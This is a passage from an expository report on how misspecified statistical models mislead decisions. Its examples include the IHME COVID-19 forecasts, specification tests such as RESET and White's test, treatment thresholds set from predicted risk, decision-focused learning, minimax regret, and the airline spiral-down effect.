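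The White House used the same numbers to decide how long restrictions should last, and for that decision a forecast that was too low was more dangerous than one that was too high. Deborah Birx, who coordinated its coronavirus response, cited the model on 29 March. KCUR (2020) pointed out at the time that the presidential guidelines ran only to 30 April, whereas IHME had assumed strict measures until 1 June. When the forecast fell to about 60,000 deaths, President Trump "latched onto a sign of hope", according to a Politico article excerpted by KFF Health News. Another passage of the article, quoted in Hot Air's *How overly optimistic modeling distorted Trump team's coronavirus response* (2020), says the drop gave the administration and some governors the confidence to suggest reopening by summer. These are journalists' accounts, and they do not establish that restrictions would have lasted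 longer under a different forecast.

The White House's Council of Economic Advisers then published a cruder curve on 5 May, a "cubic fit" in which deaths fell almost to zero by 15 May. Mediaite's *FLASHBACK* (2020) reports that more than 1,000 people died on 15 May. In Three-Toed Sloth's *How Not to Fit a Trend* (2020), a statistician imitates the curve by fitting a cubic polynomial to the logarithm of daily deaths. IHME's bell curve is a quadratic on the same logarithmic scale.

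### The critics, the defence and the new model

Three epidemiologists and biostatisticians, Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020), published the most cited criticism, *Caution Warranted*, in mid-April. They agreed that hospitals should prepare for a surge but objected that the model had "no epidemiologic basis". They compared it to Farr's law, an old rule by which epidemics rise and fall along a normal curve. They wrote that many such curves fit early data about equally well but predict different durations and death tolls. They also doubted that distancing would work equally well everywhere, since China had imposed stricter and earlier measures than other countries. Their most important objection for this report was that IHME's intervals left out the possibility that the curve's form was wrong, while readers were taking the upper limits for a worst case.

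They also pointed to large revisions. On 27 March IHME forecast 10,243 deaths in New York, and three days later it forecast 15,546. Theo Vos of IHME replied, in KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed*, that such changes were "well within the uncertainty bounds". The second forecast did fall within the first interval, which ran from 5,167 to 26,444. But on 4 May IHME forecast 32,132 deaths, with a lower limit of 29,248, so the whole new interval lay above the first.

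IHME's director, Christopher Murray, told Fox News that all models are flawed, that every revised national total had stayed within the original range, and that IHME's forecasts had come closest to the truth. He attributed the drop in the forecast from about 80,000 deaths to 60,000 partly to southern states distancing more than IHME had expected. A critic in the Timmerman Report thought changes to the model were the more likely cause.

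Schroeder, a philosopher who has co-written work with Murray, offers a different defence in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (2021). He argues that the figure of 60,000 deaths was a conditional projection, an estimate of deaths if the whole country adopted strict distancing and kept it up. The country did not, so the actual toll cannot refute the model. Germany, with about a quarter of the US population, had 9,000 deaths in its first wave, so 60,000 is at least conceivable for a strictly distanced United States. Schroeder concedes that IHME's staff often spoke of forecasts. If he is right, the White House's mistake was worse than trusting a bad forecast, because a projection for a country under strict measures contains no information about what happens when they end.

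His argument is a defense of the forecast totals for August, but not of errors made one day ahead. People who died of COVID-19 had typically caught it about three weeks earlier, so the next day's deaths hardly depended on whether a governor was about to issue an order.

On 4 May IHME combined the curve with a transmission model. IHME (2020) explained in *New IHME Forecast Projects Nearly 135,000 COVID-19 Deaths in US* that the new version could represent the easing of restrictions and a resurgence, which no single bell curve can. The forecast nearly doubled from the one issued only days before, which GeekWire reported as 72,433 deaths, below the lower limit of the new interval. Transmission models can also be inaccurate. A mid-April KQED article praised one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that predicted US cases would level off at 600,000, but they passed a million by the end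 of the month.

### Looking at the residuals

The simplest check is to plot the residuals, the differences between outcomes and fitted values, against each input. If the model's form is right, they scatter around zero with no pattern. For the straight line fitted to the parabola, they form a clear U.

The residuals on the White House's May 2020 chart also had a pattern. StatsChat's *Prediction is hard* (2020) notes that all the curves missed the weekly cycle in the reporting of deaths. The curves did have the wrong form in this respect, but the error mattered little for forecasting the total for August, since deaths missed at the weekend are reported in the following days. The speed of the decline mattered a great deal, but residuals from a state where deaths were still rising contained no information about it. A residual plot can therefore reveal a pattern without showing how much it matters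 for a decision. When a model has many inputs, the plot can also miss curvature that involves several of them at once.

### Ramsey's RESET test

James Ramsey devised a formal version of this check, the Regression Equation Specification Error Test (RESET), in his 1968 doctoral thesis. It tests whether powers of the model's predictions help to explain the outcome, which they should not if the relation is linear in the inputs.

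The parabola shows how it works. The fitted line predicts x − 1/6, and the square of that prediction is x² − x/3 + 1/36. The analyst now runs the regression again with this square as an extra input. Since

x² = (x − 1/6)² + x/3 − 1/36,

the new regression reproduces harm exactly, with a coefficient of 1 on the squared prediction. The whole residual disappears, and the test rejects the straight line as firmly as a test can.

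Noise makes the curve harder to detect. With 100 observations between 0 and 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.37, the line explains a little over a third of the variation in outcomes, and RESET at the usual 5% level rejects the line in only about half of all samples. If the data ran only from 0 to 0.1, the analyst would need a million observations for the same chance of rejecting it. A line may therefore pass the test only because the data are too few, too noisy or too narrow in range.

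RESET also detects only the shapes that the added powers can produce. If true harm starts below the line, then runs above it, below it and above it again, symmetrically about the midpoint of the data, the squared prediction explains none of the deviation and the analyst needs the cube as well. With two inputs, the test can entirely miss a U-shaped effect of one if its fitted slope is zero. RESET also won't detect an omitted cause, such as the factories' old ventilation, as long as average harm is still a straight line in the remaining inputs.

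### White's information matrix test and "robust" standard errors

Halbert White's 1982 test compares two measures of how much information the data contain about the parameters. Both come from the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gives the data. The first is the average square of its slope as a parameter changes, and the second is its average curvature at the peak. If the model is correct, the two match once the sample is large. For the slope of the line through the parabola, the first is 11/7 (about 1.57) times the second, because the squared residuals are largest at the ends of the range, where observations have the most influence on the slope.

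A mismatch can have other causes. Noise that is larger at both ends of the range would produce the same ratio even if the relation were straight, and outcomes that don't follow the normal distribution can also make the test reject. The test also performs poorly in small samples. A rejection therefore means something in the model is wrong, but not necessarily the part the decision depends on.

Many analysts skip the diagnosis and use standard errors that remain valid when the two measures disagree. Statisticians call them "sandwich" standard errors because the formula puts the squared-slope measure between two copies of the inverse of the curvature. The lower t-value in the Los Angeles example came from such a formula. For the parabola with 100 observations, the textbook standard error of the slope is 0.026, while the sandwich standard error is 0.032, which matches how much the estimated slope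 actually varies from sample to sample.

Despite its name, the "robust" sandwich estimator measures uncertainty only about the best-in-class slope. With enough observations, the analyst can be extremely sure that this slope is 1. But at 2.24, the level the planner ought to choose, true harm rises by about 4.5 per unit, and no number of observations between 0 and 1 will bring 4.5 into the confidence interval.

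The statistician David Freedman made this criticism in 2006, in *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"*. He argued that if the model is nearly right, the usual standard errors are nearly right too, and the sandwich adds little. If the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich may correct the variance, but the estimate itself probably means nothing. He allowed one exception, for estimates that serve only as descriptions. The best-in-class line is a good description of harm between 0 and 1, and someone who wants only that should use the sandwich, but the planner wanted a prediction at 5.17.

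### Comparison with a flexible fit

RESET tests for particular shapes of departure from the model. An analyst who does not know which shape to expect can fit a flexible curve and see where it differs from the model. For the parabola, it is enough to divide the input's range into ten equal parts and average the harm in each, because the averages follow the bend. With enough data, this method finds almost any smooth departure, but it needs much more data than a test aimed at the right shape. With many inputs, most of the cells formed by dividing their ranges will be empty.

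IHME's sum of 13 bells was a comparison of this kind, and it showed that one bell was often too narrow. But it could show this only in places where deaths had stopped rising. In states where deaths were still rising, a flexible curve would have fitted the growth as well as the bell did but given no usable forecast, which is why the modellers wanted a rigid formula.

If an analyst finds a departure from the model and uses the same data to revise it, the new model's intervals will contain the true value less often than stated. The textbook formula assumes the model was chosen in advance. Suppose an analyst tries 20 unrelated extra terms, none with a real effect, and reports the one that looks strongest. The chance that at least one of the 20 intervals at the 95% level excludes zero is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

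Keeping a model because it passed a specification test can also make its confidence intervals less reliable. In the noisy parabola example, suppose an analyst uses a quadratic if RESET rejects the line and otherwise keeps the line. The analyst then reports a 95% interval for average harm at x = 2, where the true value is 4. In the half of samples where RESET fails to detect the curve, the interval typically runs from about 1.4 to 2.2. Over all samples, the interval contains the true value only about half the time. It would have done so 95% of the time if the analyst had chosen a quadratic beforehand.

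Choosing the model on one half of the data and computing the interval from the other half fixes the first problem, and the 64% falls back to 5%. The second problem remains, because if the first half doesn't reveal the curve, the second half gives a valid interval around the wrong line.

### Scoring predictions on later data

Testing a model on randomly held-out data guards against overfitting to noise. It does not protect against a wrong functional form outside the range of the data, because the held-out cases come from the same range as the rest. On the noiseless parabola, a line fitted to a random half of the data has a mean squared error of about 0.0056 on both halves, so the test does not reveal that the form is wrong.

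It helps to set aside one end of the range instead. A line fitted to levels from 0 to 0.8 is 0.8x − 0.107, with a mean squared error of 0.0023 on its own data. On the levels from 0.8 to 1, its mean squared error is 0.043, nineteen times as large. The analyst learns that the model's error grows quickly outside the data it was fitted to before anyone acts on a prediction at x = 5, but still doesn't know how large the error is there.

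Forecasters can make this check by waiting, because each new day of data falls beyond the range they fitted. Murray invited comparisons over a week or two, and other modellers made one for the 13 days after 3 April. IHME's forecasts missed by an average of 22.8 deaths per state per day, against 13.2 for the other modellers' own model, which used a similar bell-shaped family but let the curve respond to daily mobile-phone data on distancing. Such comparisons test the form of the curve just beyond the old data, where the decision-maker needs it. But a four-month forecast can't be scored until four months have passed, and a good score at two weeks is weak evidence about August, because a bell-shaped curve and a slower decline can stay close together for some time around the peak.

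### Checking the coverage of intervals

A model with a mediocre point forecast can still be useful if its intervals are accurate. Statisticians at the University of Sydney and two American universities, including Roman Marchant and Sally Cripps, counted how often the next day's deaths in each state fell inside IHME's 95% intervals. The University of Sydney's *US COVID-19 deaths "poorly predicted" by IHME model* (2020) gives the share of states outside as "over 70 percent", and Cripps told the news site STAT that outcomes had been outside "70% of the time". That figure was the worst result over the first days of forecasts. Only 27% of states were inside for the forecasts of 1 April. With accurate intervals, two or three of the fifty states would be outside on a typical day, rather than about 36.

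This discredits the intervals but is weak evidence against the bell shape. IHME fitted cumulative deaths and treated the errors on successive days as independent. Each day's cumulative total contains the previous day's, so the errors are strongly related, and the method counted much of the same information repeatedly. The modellers with the mobile-phone data kept a bell-shaped family of curves but changed the assumptions about noise, among other things. They fitted daily deaths instead, and 98% of outcomes over the next 13 days fell inside their 95% intervals.

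For its 5 April forecasts, IHME began basing its intervals on the size of its past errors. More outcomes then fell inside the intervals, but the Sydney group thought this was probably because the intervals were wider. Coverage alone is easy to achieve, since an interval from zero to a million deaths would always contain the outcome. A fair check also has to measure width and count misses separately for the periods that matter, because an interval that holds in 95% of quiet weeks and fails in every surge may still have good average coverage.

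### Combining models

Jewell and colleagues advised policymakers to consult several models. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, run by academics and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, put this into practice. It gathered forecasts from more than 90 groups and combined them each week into a single forecast, called an ensemble.

Averaging forecasts tends to work because the squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Suppose three models forecast 60, 100 and 140 deaths, and 110 people die. The average squared error is 1,167 and the variance is 1,067, so the average forecast of 100 has a squared error of only 100. If the models instead forecast 60, 65 and 70, the variance is only 17, so the average forecast has a squared error of 2,025, slightly below the individual forecasts' average of 2,042.

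Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Individual and Ensemble Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality in the United States*, found that the Hub's ensemble gave the most consistently accurate forecasts of deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. Of the 27 individual models they evaluated, a third failed to beat a naive baseline. Forecast errors twenty weeks ahead were three to five times as large as those one week ahead.

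Forecasts of cases were worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez et al., 2024) again found that ensembles did better than other approaches. But when cases were climbing in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the forecasts' 95% intervals. Most of the models relied on data from the same recent weeks, so when the trend turned they tended to be wrong in the same direction. An ensemble reduces the effect of one team's mistakes but does little to correct a mistake that all the teams share. Similarly, averaging six curves for the O-rings could not account for a seventh that nobody had listed.

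### Where there are no data

Suppose two epidemics have the same deaths up to the peak, after which deaths fall along a bell curve in one and halve every four weeks in the other. Data up to the peak give identical residual plots, RESET statistics, information matrix tests, flexible fits, scores and coverage rates for both, so none of these checks can distinguish them. Similarly, the flight data could not distinguish two O-ring curves that differed only below 53°F. The checks can detect a form that is wrong within the range of the observations, and with enough data they usually do. Outside that range, an analyst has to argue from knowledge of how the disease spreads and how people respond to it, or work out how bad the decision could be if the form is wrong, as some economists do for interest rates.

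## Choosing medical treatment from a predicted risk

A doctor who suspects an illness can treat it aggressively or watch the patient and wait. Often the only guide is a predicted probability of illness, and the usual rule is to treat if the prediction exceeds a threshold and to watch otherwise. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, worked out how much harm this rule can do when the prediction model has the wrong shape. The harm could grow without limit for the planner with the parabola, but here it is bounded because a probability stays between 0 and 1. It can still be greater than the harm of deciding with no data.

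### Where the threshold comes from

Let p be the probability that a patient is ill. Treating a healthy patient does some harm H, for example through side effects. Treating an ill patient does some good G, compared with watching. Treatment is better on average if pG is greater than (1 − p)H, which means

p > H / (H + G).

If treating a patient who has the disease does four times as much good as treating a patient without it does harm, the doctor should treat every patient whose risk of having the disease is above 1/5. Pauker and Kassirer published this result in 1975, apparently before anyone else.

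US guidelines for preventing breast cancer use such a threshold. An online calculator from the National Cancer Institute predicts the probability that a healthy woman will develop invasive breast cancer within five years. In 2009 the American Society of Clinical Oncology recommended that doctors consider a preventive drug if this probability is above 1.66%. In this case, "ill" in the formula means that the woman would develop cancer without the drug. The threshold is right if G is about 59 times H. Dominitz and Manski found no reasoning in the documentation for a nearly identical figure, the 1.7% in the National Comprehensive Cancer Network's 2026 guideline. They also thought it curious that the figure is the same for all women, since age and other illnesses may affect both H and G. Advice on colorectal cancer screening does vary with age, and for people over 85 it amounts to a threshold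 of 100%.

### Which prediction errors do harm

Dominitz and Manski simplify the problem by assuming that treatment leaves ill and healthy patients equally well off. They give any treated patient a welfare of u, which is between 0 and 1. A patient who is only watched has a welfare of 1 if healthy and 0 if ill. If the probability of illness is p, average welfare is 1 − p with watching and u with treatment, so treatment is better when p is above the threshold 1 − u.

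A prediction error does harm only if the prediction and the true risk are on opposite sides of the threshold. The regret is then the distance from the true risk to the threshold. Take u = 0.5, so that the threshold is 50%:

| True risk | Predicted risk | Prediction error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 35 points | 0 |
| 52% | 48% | 4 points | 0.02 |
| 90% | 48% | 42 points | 0.40 |

Squared error, the usual measure of fit, is about 77 times as large for the harmless error in the first row as for the harmful one in the second. When the decision is wrong, the threshold lies between the prediction and the truth, so regret can't exceed the prediction error. This bound is half the general one for a uniform error, because the value of treatment is known here. A very accurate model is therefore always safe, but a model doesn't have to be accurate to be safe.

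Medical researchers often judge a model by the "area under the curve", the probability that it predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen ill patient than for a randomly chosen healthy one. Halving every prediction would leave this measure unchanged, but many women's predicted risk would fall below the 1.66% threshold and they would no longer get the drug. Dominitz and Manski know of no way to use the measure to help choose a threshold.

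### The largest possible regret

Doctors do not know the true risks, so they can calculate only how large their regret might be. Each possible set of true risks is a "state". A rule's regret in a given state is the probability that it leads to the wrong treatment, over all the samples the doctor might have drawn, multiplied by the loss when it does. The *minimax regret* criterion, which Savage proposed in 1951, is to choose the rule with the smallest maximum regret across all states.

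Suppose u is 0.5 and the doctor has no data. The worst-case regret is then 0.5 for either choice. It occurs if the doctor watches and every patient is ill, or if the doctor treats and every patient is healthy. A prediction model ought to lower this worst-case regret.

Dominitz and Manski divide patients into four equally large groups, numbered 0 to 3, which could stand for levels of a test result. The true risk in each group can be any multiple of 5% from 0 to 100%, so there are 21⁴ = 194,481 possible combinations of risks, or states. In each state they fit five models with unlimited data, so each fit is the best in its class. The first model gives every patient the average risk. The second is a straight line. The third is a logit, the S-shaped curve from the O-ring analysis, fitted here by least squares. The fourth is a yes-or-no classifier with a single cut-off, placed to misclassify as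 few patients as possible. The fifth estimates each group's risk separately and is correct in every state.

The table gives the maximum regret. In the first column, treatment is worth 0.5 to everyone and the threshold is 50%. In the other two columns, treatment is worth 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 in the four groups, so the proper thresholds are 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% respectively.

| Model | Equal values, threshold 50% | Unequal values, best common threshold | Unequal values, proper thresholds |
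|---|---|---|---|
| No data | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average risk for everyone | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Straight line | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Logit | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Yes-or-no classifier | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Correct model | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |

The line's 0.34 comes from a U-shaped risk, for example true risks of 95%, 5%, 5% and 100% in four equal groups of patients. The least-squares line through these points is almost level and predicts 49%, 50.5%, 52% and 53.5%. A doctor who follows it watches the first group, nearly all of whom are ill, and treats the second and third, nearly all of whom are healthy. The harm is 0.45 per patient in each of these three groups, which averages to 0.34 over all patients. A logit curve cannot follow a U either, because it only rises or only falls.

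With this much data, any residual plot would show the U shape, so the figures apply to a doctor who never checks the model. The doctor also does not need to fit a line to four groups, because estimating four separate risks is easy. But with dozens of patient characteristics, separate estimates are no longer feasible, and the doctor has to use some simplified model.

### Wrong model or wrong threshold

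The unequal values show how much harm comes from each source. The correct model with one common threshold has a maximum regret of 0.28, all from the threshold. (The exact figure is 0.30, which the 5% steps slightly understate.) If the common threshold is 50%, for example, patients in the first group get treatment at a risk of 55%, although they should get it only above 90%. The straight line with the proper thresholds has a maximum regret of 0.20, all from the model. With both faults, the maximum regret is 0.44, a little less than the sum of the two because the worst state is not the same in each case.

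With no data, the doctor would watch the first two groups and treat the other two, for a maximum regret of 0.20. By this measure, a doctor who applies one threshold to everyone does worse with perfect predictions than with no data. That result depends on how unequal the values are. With the less unequal values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the correct model with a common threshold has a maximum regret of 0.18, compared with 0.30 with no data. The line has a maximum regret of 0.39, which is still worse than having no data.

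Which of the wrong models is least harmful also depends on what the treatment is worth to patients. The classifier is the best of them when the threshold is 50%, because misclassifying a patient then means treating that patient wrongly. If treatment is worth only 0.2 to everyone, the proper threshold is 80%, but the classifier still separates patients at about 50%. Its maximum regret is then 0.30, compared with 0.20 when decisions are made without data. The logit does even worse, at 0.40, and Dominitz and Manski have no definite explanation for this.

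### If risk is known to rise

Doctors often know something about the shape of a risk. Suppose they are sure that it never falls from one group to the next. Only 10,626 of the 194,481 states meet this condition, which excludes the U-shaped ones. The next table uses equal values and a threshold of 50%.

| Model | Any risks, unlimited data | Any risks, 40 patients | Rising risks, unlimited data | Rising risks, 40 patients |
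|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk for everyone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Straight line | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Logit | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Yes-or-no classifier | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Correct model | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

With unlimited data, the line's maximum regret falls from 0.34 to 0.08 and the logit's from 0.31 to 0.05, though both models are still wrong. The line now does worst when the four groups' risks are 20%, 20%, 20% and 100%. It predicts 52% for the third group, so the doctor treats these patients unnecessarily, which causes a regret of 0.3 for a quarter of all patients.

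Knowing the shape also helps a doctor who has no data. If the doctor watches the two lower groups and treats the two upper ones, the maximum regret is 0.25, half the earlier figure. It is therefore fairer to compare the line's maximum regret of 0.08 with 0.25, and the improvement is still large.

The knowledge can be used to choose the thresholds instead of the model. A single average risk for everyone ignores the differences between groups, and with a threshold of 50% its maximum regret remains 0.25. With thresholds of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% for the four groups, the maximum regret falls to 0.08, the same as the line's.

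The limit of 0.08 holds only if the belief that risks rise is correct. With no restriction on the risks, data on some patients do not limit the possible regret for others. If researchers have studied only one of the four groups and doctors assume that the other three have the same risk, maximum regret is half the share of patients in the unstudied groups, or 0.375, however accurate the study was.

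### When a small sample does less harm

With 40 patients, ten from each group, the correct model's maximum regret rises from 0 to 0.04, as expected from noise, but the line's falls from 0.34 to 0.25. With unequal values and a common threshold, maximum regret falls from 0.44 to 0.34 for the line, from 0.43 to 0.32 for the logit and from 0.28 to 0.18 for the correct model. Dominitz and Manski estimated these figures from 50 simulated samples per state. Taking the largest of many noisy averages tends to overstate the maximum, so simulation error does not explain the fall.

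Sampling noise helps when unlimited data would lead to the wrong treatment every time. Suppose a group has a true risk of 15% and the doctor uses a treatment threshold of 10% when the proper one is 50%. With unlimited data, the estimate is 15% and the doctor always treats the group by mistake. With ten patients, the estimate exceeds 10% only if at least two of them are ill, which happens in 46% of samples. In the other 54%, the doctor correctly withholds treatment by luck. Similarly, in the U-shaped state, the line's predictions are within a few percentage points of the threshold, and in a small sample they often fall on the other side of it.

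Deliberate randomisation has the same effect. If the doctor has no data and tosses a coin for each patient, half of the patients get the right treatment even in the worst state. Maximum regret is then 0.25, lower than for the line with unlimited data. Dominitz and Manski suspect that sampling noise acts as accidental randomisation. This doesn't justify small studies, because noise reduces harm only when the model or threshold is wrong, and correcting the model or threshold reduces harm much more.

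### Fitting the model to the decision

Changing the threshold is one way to compensate for a wrong model. Another is to choose the model's parameters to improve the decisions rather than the fit, which researchers call *decision-focused learning*.

Gupta and Huang (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients*, tested this on a cost curve with one bend. The decision is whether to act, and the average cost of acting depends on an input x spread evenly from 0 to 2. The cost is 2 − 4x until x reaches 0.55, then stays at −0.2. A negative cost is a gain, so the right policy is to act whenever x is above 0.5.

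The least-squares line through this curve is about 0.84 − 0.74x, which crosses zero at 1.14. Someone who follows it fails to act between 0.5 and 1.14 and loses about 42% of the possible gain. The line 0.5 − x predicts costs less accurately, but someone who follows it loses nothing because it correctly crosses zero at 0.5. In the experiment, only Gupta and Huang's method approached the best possible result as the sample grew. Least squares and several earlier decision-focused methods did not. When the true cost was a straight line, every method came within 0.6% of the best result with only 20 observations.

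Fitting a model to the decision is difficult because the total harm changes only when a patient's predicted risk crosses the threshold. As the parameters vary, the total harm therefore moves in flat steps, and standard search methods need a slope to follow. Earlier methods replaced the steps with a smooth function, but the justification for many of them assumes that a good model predicts each outcome almost exactly, which a misspecified model generally cannot do. Gupta and Huang replace each step with a short ramp and make the ramps steeper as data accumulate. However, the search may stop at parameters that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall.

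Elmachtoub and colleagues also explain why ordinary fitting can do better when the model is nearly right. They split regret into a part that remains with unlimited data, a part that shrinks like 1/√n, and a part that shrinks like 1/n, where n is the sample size. Fitting to the decision never makes the first part larger than ordinary fitting does, and it removes the second. But if the model is correct, neither method has the first two parts, and ordinary fitting has the smaller third part because its estimates vary less from sample to sample. If the model is only slightly wrong, ordinary fitting can still make extremely large regrets rarer. These theorems cover large samples and decisions that can be adjusted smoothly, such as how much stock to order, so they apply only loosely to a choice between treating and watching.

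More recent experiments support decision-focused fitting when the model is clearly wrong. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (Tan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) combined it with a safeguard against prediction errors and applied it to transport and investment problems. The method often gave better decisions than competing methods despite worse predictions, and its advantage was clearest with small samples and badly misspecified models.

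In medicine, the approach has a drawback that these experiments do not measure. Researchers with a correct model can publish its predictions and let each doctor or patient choose a threshold. But if the model is wrong and they have tuned it to a threshold of 1.66%, its predictions may mislead a woman who would accept the drug only at a risk of 5% or more.

### Objections to maximum regret

The true risks that produce the maximum regret of 0.34 may be nothing like those of the patients a doctor sees. If the true risks are 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, the straight line predicts 3%, 26%, 49% and 72%. All four predictions are on the correct side of 50%, so regret is zero. The maximum does not measure how often such harmless cases occur.

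The result also depends heavily on which risks the analyst considers possible. With no data, the minimax-regret rule is to treat if the midpoint of the possible risks is above the threshold of 1.66%. If a doctor regards every risk from 0 to 100% as possible, the midpoint is 50%, and the advice is to give the preventive drug to every woman. If the doctor is instead sure that a woman's risk is between 0.5% and 2.5%, the midpoint is 1.5%, and the advice is to watch. Raising the upper limit by half a percentage point, to 3%, moves the midpoint to 1.75% and changes the advice to treatment.

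Herman Chernoff raised a more abstract objection in 1954. Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody will choose can change the choice between the others. Suppose treatment A is worth 10 in one state and 0 in another, while B is worth 4 and 5. A has a maximum regret of 5 and B of 6, so A is the choice. Now add C, worth 0 and 12. The maximum regrets become 12 for A, 7 for B and 10 for C, and the choice switches to B. Manski replies that this kind of consistency is not a virtue in itself. He cares instead that no other option is at least as good in every state and better in some, and a unique minimax-regret choice always meets that standard.

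Minimising the maximum regret may also fail to single out one decision rule. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2024) studies policy choices in which even unlimited data may not show which option is better. When the data leave enough uncertainty, infinitely many rules have the smallest maximum regret. All of them sometimes randomise, and they can lead to quite different policies from the same data.

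The best-known alternative worst-case criterion is maximin, which ranks options only by their worst outcomes. *Minimax regret*, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains, compares each outcome with the best that was achievable in the same state. In the treatment problem, maximin implies that the doctor should treat everyone regardless of the data, which is absurd, because treatment is worth u for certain and watching might be worth less. Minimax regret does use the data, and in ordinary clinical trials it comes close to choosing the treatment with the better average result.

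Bayesians object to both criteria. They would assign a probability to each state and choose the treatment with the highest average welfare. A doctor who thinks there is one chance in a thousand of a U-shaped risk would then give that possibility very little weight, whereas under minimax regret it alone can determine the choice of treatment. In *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019), Manski does not object to the Bayesian approach if the decision-maker has credible probabilities. But he thinks people often lack them, and that Bayesians may then suggest a default distribution, which can determine the decision even if no one believes it.

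The breast-cancer threshold illustrates his point. A default prior that spreads probability evenly from 0 to 100% has an average risk of 50%, so a Bayesian who adopted it and had no data would give every woman the drug. Minimax regret leads to the same bad decision if the doctor treats every risk as possible, so it also requires outside knowledge. Its advantage is that the doctor has to defend only a range of risks, not a probability for each one. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) treats minimax regret as the extreme case in which the decision-maker admits every possible prior distribution. A doctor who can rule out some priors but cannot settle on one can take a middle position and minimise the largest average regret over those that remain.

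## Airline seats and prices: when decisions produce the data the model is fitted to

A doctor's treatment threshold has no effect on the patients in the study behind it, but an airline bases the number of seats it keeps for full-fare passengers on past full-fare sales, which depend on how many seats it kept before. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, showed that a wrong assumption about customers can then make full-fare sales, the number of reserved seats and revenue fall from flight to flight. Yet a shop that repeatedly fits a straight line to curved demand can end up charging almost exactly the right price.

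### The spiral-down effect

Airlines often set the number of reserved seats, called the protection level, by a rule that Littlewood published in 1972. A seat held for a full-fare customer brings in the full fare F only if such a customer turns up, while a seat released brings in the cheap fare C. The airline should therefore choose the protection level ℓ at which

P(full-fare demand > ℓ) = C/F.

If the fares are 400 and 100, ℓ is the number that full-fare demand exceeds on a quarter of flights. The airline estimates ℓ as the 75th percentile of the demand it has recorded.

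The rule assumes that full-fare demand is the same whether or not cheap seats are on sale. But some customers who would pay the full fare buy a cheap seat if one is available. *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009) works through an extreme case with 60 seats and 50 customers, all of whom behave this way.

| Flights | Seats reserved | Full-fare sales | Cheap sales | Revenue per flight |
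|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2 to 4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5 to 16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17 to 64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65 to 256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257 to 1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| from 1,025 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

The airline starts with the best possible policy, reserving every seat for full-fare customers, and all 50 customers pay 400. It records a full-fare demand of 50 and reserves 50 seats on the next flight. Ten customers take the ten remaining cheap seats, so recorded demand drops to 40. The 75th percentile of recorded demand stays at 50 until three of the four figures are 40, so the airline next reduces the number of reserved seats on the fifth flight. Each step lasts four times as long as the one before, because the lower figure has to fill three quarters of a growing record. With one flight a day, revenue reaches its minimum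 in under nine months, whereas an airline that used only its latest flight's figure would reach that minimum on the sixth flight.

The airline eventually forecasts no full-fare demand and observes none, so residual plots, coverage counts and scores on later flights would show no problem. The same kinds of checks exposed the flaws in the COVID-19 forecasts.

The airline's model has the wrong form because its class contains only constants, while full-fare sales between 10 and 60 reserved seats are ℓ − 10, a line with slope 1. As with the parabola, the best fit in the class depends on where the data lie, which here is determined by the airline's own decisions.

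### When the spiral goes down

The outcome depends on how the number of customers compares with the number of seats. Eijken restates the paper's propositions for the case where every customer is flexible and the airline counts everyone who asks for a ticket, including those it turns away. If there are fewer customers than seats, the protection level falls to zero. If the two numbers are equal, it stays where it started. If there are more customers than seats, it rises until every passenger pays the full fare. For example, with 70 customers and 60 seats, 40 of them reserved for full-fare passengers, 20 people buy cheap tickets and the other 50 ask for full-fare ones, so the airline reserves more seats next time. If it had counted only the tickets it sold, it would have recorded 40 full-fare sales and kept reserving 40 seats.

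When demand is random, whether the protection level spirals down also depends on the fares. Suppose recorded full-fare demand equals the current protection level on average, as it does on full flights where flexible customers take whatever is on sale. If the airline assumes normally distributed demand with a known spread, the level spirals down whenever the cheap fare C is more than half the full fare F, because the rule then calls for fewer seats than average recorded demand, which lowers the next average. If it assumes exponentially distributed demand with mean m, the rule gives a protection level of ℓ = m × ln(F/C), which is less than m when C/F is above 1/e, or about 0.37. When C/F is below the threshold for the assumed distribution, the level tends to spiral upwards.

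Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), in a conference abstract with the same title as the paper, describe a less extreme example, a flight with 100 seats and fares of 1 and 0.7. On average, 50 customers want only cheap seats, 50 are flexible and 50 will pay only the full fare, and they arrive in that order. The best protection level is 95. The airline's model counts half of the flexible customers as full-fare demand and gives a level of 70, which costs about 6% of revenue. But if the airline keeps adjusting the level based on its full-fare sales, the level falls to the worst possible value and the loss grows to about 26%.

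An airline that reserves no seats still fills as many as it would under any other policy, each for at least the cheap fare, so it can lose at most a share 1 − C/F of its revenue. This limit is 75% in the first example and 30% in the second. In Eijken's simulations, with half the customers flexible and fares of 1 and 0.7, the loss was about 7%, but it occurred within five flights.

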